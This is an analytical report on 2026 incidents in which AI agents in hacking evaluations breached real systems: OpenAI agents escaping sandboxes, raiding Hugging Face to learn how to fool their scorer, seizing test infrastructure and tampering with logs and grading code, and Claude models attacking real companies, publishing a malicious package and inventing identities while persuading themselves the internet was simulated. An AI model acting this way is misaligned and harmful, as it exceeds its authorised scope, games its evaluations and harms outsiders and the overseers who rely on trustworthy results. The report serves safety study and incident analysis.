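Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. The company said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyze the attack. It reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but said it had found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

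Hugging Face was still assessing the damage at that point. OpenAI later described a larger loss of confidentiality, with stolen credentials for databases, code repositories, and Hugging Face's messaging platform and cloud services, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. Agents also copied some private data into public Hugging Face datasets, partly in encrypted form, so that other agents could download it. OpenAI's account does not contradict the finding that the public models were safe, which is important because other people download and run them.

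On July 27, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the attack. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) considers the attack very sophisticated and the timeline a crash course in modern security. According to the timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the breakdown by day.

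| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and networks |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 44% of the actions took place on July 11. The actions in the first two days were mostly preparation, before the agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems. The company says the attacker was inside for roughly two and a half days, which fits the 58 hours between the first leak of private server files and the last recorded action.

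The timeline also shows how different the attack looked to Hugging Face, which described a single autonomous agent that used several OpenAI models and made thousands of small decisions in short-lived environments. The company couldn't see the message board, where hundreds of agents were dividing up the work, arguing over who controlled shared files, and asking one another for help.

### Six days at OpenAI

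Most of what people outside OpenAI know about the agents' reasoning comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions to study. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, or whether they attacked unrelated targets. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

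OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge an incentive to be careful, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators in, but they say they stand by their findings.

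The amount of material was a more serious problem than the redactions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify most of this, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, its summary of the draft change with the harmless-looking description didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

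These limits affect some findings more than others. To check how complete their data was, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. The count of agents on the board is therefore fairly reliable. Conclusions about the agents' goals are weaker, because they depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of terse and often confusing text.

### Answers or the scorer

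OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day and disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and suspected that Hugging Face hosted them. METR and Redwood Research conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on July 11. An agent could have several reasons.

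| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, or gain access to it or its code | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the target | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had both of the disputed motives, so this list alone can't settle the question. When asked for each agent's main motive, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the categories overlap. An agent that wanted records of earlier attempts may have been looking for a method to copy, or for clues about how the scorer had treated those attempts.

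The order of events favours METR's interpretation. Agents could compute their flags by July 9, two days before they entered Hugging Face's servers, so they didn't need to steal the flags. A working exploit would still have been valuable, because it would have satisfied the judge they expected. But most of the tasks on the board had never been solved by any model, and many agents were already confident that theirs had no solution, so they had little reason to search for one.

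Some evidence also supports OpenAI's interpretation. The search began with records of another model's attempts at similar tasks, and agents later downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker was looking for "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", reasoning that even logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas.

METR's account is more convincing for the agents that organized the work, because they had spent days studying the scorer and treated Hugging Face as another place to look. The hundreds of agents that joined on July 11 seem to have had a vaguer hope of finding something useful. Some thought Hugging Face might host the scorer or their targets, and METR couldn't find out why they thought so.

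The difference affects how a developer should respond. If the agents were looking for solutions, keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the incentive to break in. If they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, hiding the answers wouldn't help, and the behaviour is more worrying, because they would have attacked an outsider to learn how to deceive the system evaluating them. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped in either case.

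### What the agents wrote about scope and ethics

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. But it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so it can't say what share of the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope.

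METR describes one agent that saw that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, perhaps to reach hidden records. In METR's paraphrase, the agent called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. Its refusal shows that an agent in these runs could reach the right conclusion from what it saw on the board. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents METR tracked didn't join the attack, but it isn't known how many stayed out for ethical reasons.

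Ethical concerns more often changed what an agent did during the attack than whether it took part. One agent held a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the risk, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another considered using an email account it had found on the Modal customer's computer to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

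So the agents had some sense of limits but applied it inconsistently. They refused to send a polite email while hundreds of them were breaking into the company's servers. They may have treated the board as an authority and taken its approval of the attack as permission. METR notes that agents may have understood requests and assignments they received there as instructions.

None of the agents reported the attack to a human. METR's search found at most six that considered reporting what others were doing. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. They didn't look for another way to reach someone. The agents may have had no obvious channel for reporting, and METR doesn't say that OpenAI had given them one.

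The agents often tried to get around automated security checks at both companies, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human attention. This fits the view that they were focused on the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol did the search, however, and could have missed subtler cases.

### A cheat and a breach in the same act

In the earlier cases, either the cheating or the breach was doubtful. o1-preview cheated without clearly committing a breach, and ROME's mining was probably a breach but not a cheat. OpenAI's agents used strangers' credentials in May to look for a missing file, which is closer to trying to finish a task than to cheating on it.

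The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the definition of a breach. The company's access controls protected private data and source code, and the agents ran commands on its servers and copied its files without authorization. On either account of the motive, the agents were also trying to pass a test without doing what it was supposed to measure.

To get the 731-megabyte CyberGym file, an agent forged a pass with signing material stolen from Hugging Face and used it to download the file from a private account. The download was both a theft from a Hugging Face user and an attempt to cheat on OpenAI's test, so the cheating was not just an internal problem for OpenAI.

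The agents broke into Hugging Face, but their attempt to cheat apparently failed. METR found no sign that anything from Hugging Face helped an agent fool the scorer, and many runs ended before their agents could submit an answer. The scores therefore couldn't have revealed the attack, just as scores couldn't reveal ROME's mining.

Many agents were trying to cheat as a group. They shared credentials and methods that couldn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chance of passing so that others could learn from an experiment. The usual idea of reward hacking, in which an agent pursues its own score, also doesn't fully explain this behavior. Cooperating made the attack more capable, because an agent with a solvable task, or one whose run was about to end, could still contribute to the break-in.

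## Attacks on the computers that run the tests: OpenAI, July 2026

Besides attacking Hugging Face in July, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluations attacked the systems that ran the tests, starting on July 9. On July 19, agents took control of a whole cluster of machines. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, but they did set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs.

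### Why test machines are a special case

A breach of a machine that runs or grades tests can corrupt the evidence developers use to judge their models. Most obviously, an agent that controls the scorer can pass its own test without doing the task.

An attack on a grading machine can also change the results of agents that never tried to cheat. Averaging normally dilutes a rare cheat, but if one agent altered a machine that grades 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes in a batch, it would affect a fifth of the batch. If the altered scorer gives every attempt full marks, a training algorithm that compares attempts at the same task finds no difference between them and learns nothing from those episodes. If the scorer favours some irrelevant behaviour, the model learns that behaviour.

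The third risk is that the developer may not be able to tell what happened. Investigators rely on logs, and an agent with full control of a machine can usually change the logs stored there. A false score is then hard to spot, because the records needed to detect it come from the same machine.

OpenAI's research environment supplied containers for both training and evaluation, so the possible damage wasn't limited to one benchmark.

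### A false copy of a trusted image

A container starts from an image, a packaged copy of the software and files it needs. OpenAI's package server stored copies of images as well as software packages, and test machines could request them by name.

From July 9, an agent tried to get its own software image onto the target it was supposed to attack. Related runs first uploaded the image to an outside storage platform, using an account with leaked credentials. The agent then used a zero-day flaw to make the package server store the image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, the benchmark related to ExploitGym. If OpenAI's system had then created or restarted the target, it could have loaded the agent's image, letting the agent run commands there and complete the task.

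The substitution worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload loaded the false image. The agent still needed its target to start fresh. That may help explain why 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave resetting the target as a reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face, although some may have just wanted a clean copy to work on.

This was a breach even though nobody used the false image, because the agent corrupted a shared store that other tests relied on. The agent was apparently trying to change only its own target, but any test that requested the trusted image could have received the false one. Another agent might then have passed with no effort, or failed because the flaw it was looking for wasn't there. How far the damage could spread depended on how OpenAI shared its images.

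Two agents also separately gained root access to the virtual machines containing their sandboxes on July 9. OpenAI's o1-preview could have gained roughly this kind of access in 2024, when it found the open Docker interface.

### What agents controlled on July 19

OpenAI describes two attacks on July 19, in separate runs. In one, agents noticed a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel of the machine they were running on. They found a published exploit and adapted it. Containers share their host's kernel, so the flaw let the agents out of one of the package server's containers and gave them root access to the worker machine underneath. From there they could move to connected systems. OpenAI could have known about this flaw, unlike the zero-days that agents had used earlier in the month.

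In the other run, agents used a key and code that earlier agents had left behind to become administrators of the package server again. They then gained full control of a cluster, which OpenAI says supported its virtual machine environments. These agents ran on a different unreleased model. It was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

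The agents also created public network entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. As with the tunnel in the ROME case, the danger was that an outsider could use them, even if the agents had no harmful purpose for them.

OpenAI gives a single timeline for the day, which doesn't always make clear which run an event belonged to.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity linked to the package server |
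| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root access to a worker machine |
| 16:35 | Agents start containers with broad access to the host, and one opens a copy of a worker machine's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 16:50–17:00 | An agent takes over the connections to a live test target |
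| 17:34 | Agents capture a flag |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials, but an attacker who could interfere with the sensors might be able to hide later activity.

The takeover of the test target is the clearest case of an agent interfering with other agents' tests. OpenAI says other agents were connecting to the endpoints that the agent had replaced, but it doesn't say what those other agents received or whether any of their scores changed.

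OpenAI says the agents solved the intended challenge by developing a working exploit, which would normally be an honest success. But half an hour earlier, an agent had been controlling the connections to a target in the same evaluation. If that was the target the agents exploited, capturing the flag isn't enough on its own to establish that the test still measured what OpenAI intended.

### Changed settings and private grading code

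Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes a later OpenAI account in *AI #195*. According to that account, on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, alter evaluation settings and obtain private grading code. OpenAI's August technical report doesn't give the number of agents involved that day or mention stolen grading code.

If METR is right, the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. That information was on OpenAI's own machines. If the code they obtained on July 19 was the ExploitGym scorer, it would have shown them that OpenAI had never set up the judge they feared and that a computed flag was enough to pass.

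Changing the settings is potentially more serious than reading the code, because a changed setting can affect every test that uses it, while knowing how the scorer works lets an agent cheat on its own task. Only five agents changed the settings, compared with about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how serious a breach is.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes the July 19 attacks as hacks of OpenAI itself. That seems fair because, although OpenAI owned the machines, it had authorized its agents to attack only their assigned targets.

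Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers the takeover of part of OpenAI even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face, though this is debatable. The best argument for Patel's view is that sandboxes, scorers and monitors all depend on the machines they run on, so an agent that controls those machines may be able to defeat several safeguards at once.

On the other hand, Hugging Face and its users had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and the loss of their private data cannot be undone. OpenAI chose to run the tests, could rebuild its own cluster, and says its customers' data and products were unaffected. The Hugging Face attack therefore did more known harm, but the July 19 attacks are better evidence of how much control a developer could lose.

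There is also less independent evidence about July 19. METR and Redwood Research left the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure out of their investigation. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI.

### How one episode armed the next

When an episode ends, the system normally deletes the sandbox and the agent's working memory. The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 benefited from files that earlier agents had stored outside their sandboxes.

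On July 13, agents in an earlier run had made the package server execute their code, which let them copy the key it used to sign access tokens. The server accepted any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key could make themselves an administrator. The agents did so, then left the key material, the means of decrypting it and code for making tokens in a part of the server readable without a login.

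Six days later, agents running the other model found this material and made a new administrator token. They didn't have to repeat the attack that had produced the key or know how it had worked. OpenAI points out that they also didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server. A search for suspicious programs between July 13 and July 19 might therefore have found nothing, even though the server remained compromised for as long as it accepted the stolen key.

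Ending the run on July 13 would have stopped those agents but left the key valid. The false CyberGym image could also have affected a new test for as long as it stayed on the server, even with no agent active. Stopping a breach like this requires finding what the attacker left behind as well as stopping the attacker.

Patel describes the agents as three successive civilizations, each emerging from the remains of the last. This fits the reuse of the key better than the July 8 message board, which at least one agent started without having seen an earlier board. Even for July 19, "civilization" suggests more continuity than OpenAI's account supports. The later agents came from a different model and used files they had found. They didn't need to share the earlier agents' goals or know who had left the files.

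Security professionals already treat an attacker's movement after the first compromise as a large part of the problem. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Benny Lakunishok, the head of the security company Zero Networks, as saying that "the initial compromise wasn't the breach" and that the breach was what came next. The working definition used here counts the first compromise as a breach too, but Lakunishok is right that most of the harm arises afterward. A second group of agents carried out part of the later activity on July 19.

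### The clean-up

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, on the package server that agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of containers that models had started. Removing the accounts alone would not have been enough, because an agent with a valid signing key could have created another.

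OpenAI then reinstalled the worker machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the entire cluster, including its database and storage. This was a much larger job than the overnight repair in early July. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and eventually removed the package server from the sandbox environment.

Agents had stored some credentials and attack files in the account on the outside storage platform, so OpenAI had to preserve the public files as evidence and then remove them.

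By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down everything that used the affected family of research models. On July 29, they found one more version still running with little traffic. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped all training and use of the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it.

### Which results can still be trusted

In its August reports, OpenAI didn't identify any scores it had withdrawn or training data it had discarded. Its findings only partly show which results are in doubt.

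The false image probably affected no scores, since OpenAI found no workload that had loaded it. The ExploitGym scores from the week of the Hugging Face attack are less reliable, but mainly because the scorer accepted computed flags. OpenAI says the agents did all their work at Hugging Face "for no improvement on evaluation score", but this doesn't show that the scores were accurate, since many agents already had a flag that would pass.

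Results from the July 19 runs are the least reliable, at least for tests that depended on the changed settings or the replaced connections. To identify those tests, OpenAI would need reliable records of what the agents changed and when.

OpenAI found that agents had tried to tamper with their message logs, and that some had injected malicious code into the scorer's container. None of the attempts it observed to falsify an agent's record of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is some evidence that the logs are intact, but OpenAI may have missed attempts that worked, because a successful change to the logs would be harder to observe.

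Training data is harder to correct than test scores. A developer can withdraw a score and rerun the test, but training on a false reward changes the model itself. The usual remedy is to return to an earlier copy of the model, which requires knowing when the problem began, and agents were writing files to the package server as early as April 20. Isolating the research model keeps its learned behavior from spreading further, but doesn't show which of its rewards were false.

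## Real companies attacked in misconfigured exercises: Claude models, 2026

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, Claude models attacked organizations that had no part in the tests. The models used an internet connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to get from their sandboxes to the internet. The attacks were real breaches, but it isn't clear that the models were cheating.

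### Told to attack, and told there was no internet

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers. In each prompt, Claude was given a fictional target to attack and wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic blames the error on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

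In these exercises, Anthropic had turned off the filters that its released products use to block hacking requests, but the models kept their normal safety training. One agent worked alone in each run.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection, Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, and an unreleased research model went through its target machines, which had internet access. Finding and using a password is normal in a capture-the-flag exercise, so even the indirect routes involved only what is expected of participants.

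| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Got administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag from a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real one | Took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account in at least one run | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
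| Claude Mythos 5 | It saw a way to reach its target through a public software registry | Published a harmful package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and installed a remote-control script | It recognized a real company and stopped |

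The Opus 4.6 run, from January, is the most sympathetic case. The model realized that its task had become impossible and tried to abandon it, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run.

The Opus 4.7 runs did the most direct damage. The July report mentioned the stolen data, but the deleted account appears only in the September assessment. The model also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" on the company's system, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular exercise, again because a fictional target had the same name as the real one. OpenAI's model and Opus 4.7 may have attacked the same company, though neither developer names the victim.

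### The package on PyPI

Mythos 5's target was a fictional company. The model found a document saying that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Nobody had registered that package name, so if Mythos 5 did, the user's machine would install whatever the model had put in the package. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible.

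A PyPI account requires an email address, and the email providers that Mythos 5 tried first required a phone number. The model looked for a free phone number, then tried to pay for one, using payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. It spent most of its 1,881 actions on getting the package published.

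Anthropic believes that all 15 outside machines that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Mythos 5 hadn't known the company existed when it published the package.

Early on, the model had noted that the registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

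### Two searches

Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents within a day.

The search covered an incomplete list of transcripts because Anthropic hadn't known which exercises were connected to the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found another set in which Claude had internet access. These included the Opus 4.6 incident, a breach that had happened about seven months earlier.

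The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and, according to Anthropic, found the four known incidents again but no others as severe.

A reviewer running on Claude might accept another Claude model's claim that everything was simulated, as one of Anthropic's monitors did. The search did find the Mythos 5 run, where the model made that claim constantly, which is somewhat reassuring. But the search was limited to severe cases in Anthropic's own records.

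### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic reasoned that the prompts had ruled out internet access, so the models had some excuse for treating real systems as simulated. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

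By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

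Most of the new evidence comes from resampling. Researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. If a model attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

| Model | What researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
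| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never used the original upload route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Engaged with the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% with no edit |
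| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Research model, after its target shut down | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up within four turns in every replay |

The two production models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission because the company's name matched and its site was reachable. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none. Signs that the target was real changed Mythos 5's writing much more than its actions, until the evidence was conclusive.

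In July, Anthropic suggested that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The results for Opus 4.7 support this. The Mythos 5 results are less encouraging, because a reminder became much less effective after three turns and the run lasted almost 2,000 actions. A rule in the original prompt might still have worked better than a reminder halfway through, because the model would have read it before choosing a plan.

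### Biased, or misled by the prompt?

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

This gap probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. The people running the test had also told the original model in its prompt that there was no internet, so it was reasonable for it to discount signs of a real one, at least for a while.

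Other results are harder to excuse. Researchers paused the run at several points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on the PyPI plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though signs of a real internet had accumulated. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told its answer was a private note operators wouldn't read (27% compared with 13%). The prompt's false statement was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain that difference.

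Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, provide much weaker evidence. One tool turns this activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that they were real. But its descriptions sometimes contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, the attack could have continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't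 know which assumption is closer to the truth.

Anthropic did all of this analysis on its own models and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document, based on that document alone.

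### Replaying the scenario with other models

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the surrounding environment. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

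Mythos 5 did so in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. Both are a large improvement on Mythos 5, but the rates don't show a steady trend. The released versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored lower than both newer models, at 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier.

These percentages don't measure how often Claude would attack a real company, because the auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear limits comes up in practice. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, and attacking a simulation harms nobody. But Mythos 5 had been just as willing to call the real internet a simulation, so a model's confidence that its environment is fake is a poor safeguard.

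Anthropic also gave models simulated programming jobs that they could not finish inside a closed sandbox, to test whether they would break out. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, no released Claude model attacked the simulated company, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did.

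### Internet access on purpose

The Irregular incidents don't show how a model would behave if it knew it was online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found out by accident in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. OpenAI, which had a model in the same tests, says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't specify how they could use the internet.

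AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The model had also sent files and messages to real people, some containing harmful code.

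One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The runs were therefore not independent, and the 9 in 43 is not a rate for agents that start without anything left by earlier ones.

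The UK case weakens the excuse that Claude attacked outsiders only because someone had told it there was no internet access. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, since they may have thought the whole exercise was fictional. Errors in some prompts had also led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its scope. But in some runs, agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task within it.

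Another difference is concealment, which was central to the attack on the open-source project in the UK test. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the Irregular incidents. The obstacle may explain this difference better than the model does, since Mythos 5 was involved in both the UK test, where it had to get past a person, and the PyPI incident, where it had to get past an automated registry.

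AISI found no resulting real-world harm. By the working definition, the attack on the open-source project was an attempted breach, because the code never entered the project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### Breaking out and being let out

Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Claude models had "managed to escape" their isolated environments, but Anthropic had said that none of them deliberately tried to escape. The distinction matters for prevention because closing one connection would have stopped every attack from the Irregular exercises, while OpenAI's agents faced closed connections in July and found ways around them.

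The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the pattern across the industry is poor control over the places where developers remove a model's safeguards, and that models are not really escaping. That fairly describes the Irregular incidents. It also fits Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which reported that models in the company's recent evaluations had used various misconfigurations but had never broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources they weren't supposed to.

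The models might not have stayed inside a sandbox that blocked outside access. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in most of the simulated programming jobs. It didn't need to break out in the Irregular exercise, so that run provides little evidence about whether it would have.

Meta and Google have had similar incidents. The Next Web reported that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

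### The wrong target

Anthropic's four incidents all clearly meet the three-part definition of a breach. No working boundary separated the exercises from the internet, but the victims' own access controls protected real data. Some of these controls were weak, with guessable passwords or pages that required no login. The attacks were still unauthorized, because Anthropic and Irregular could authorize attacks only on their own machines, and the agents got into real systems.

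Mythos 5's breach began when the code it had uploaded to PyPI ran on other people's machines and sent back credentials. The upload alone was closer to misuse of a public service than to a breach, because PyPI lets anyone publish a package.

It is less clear whether the models were also reward hacking. Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a user at a fictional company, so a name from the real company would presumably have been the wrong answer. It attacked the wrong target by mistake, though a competent security tester would have checked who owned the site before downloading its users' data. The Opus 4.6 version made a similar mistake after trying to quit.

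The Mythos 5 run is harder to classify. Registering the missing package may have been what the exercise was meant to test, in which case the method was legitimate but was used on the wrong registry. But the model had written that the registry might be real and what that would mean. If it put getting the flag ahead of finding out whether the registry was real, the run partly resembles reward hacking, even though it didn't exploit the scorer.

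Judging by its own account of the situation, the research model came closest to cheating. It thought the neighbouring machines were targets belonging to other contestants, and it broke into one because it suspected the flag might be there. In a real competition, taking a flag from another contestant's machine would probably count as cheating.

Anthropic does not report that any of these attacks captured a flag. They were environment exploits only in the loose sense that a fault in the environment made them possible. Most of these models were apparently still trying to pass the test, unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which were trying to circumvent it.

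### Smaller intrusions on real websites

Anthropic said in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, including some that US federal, state and local agencies run. It sorted them into four kinds:

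- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

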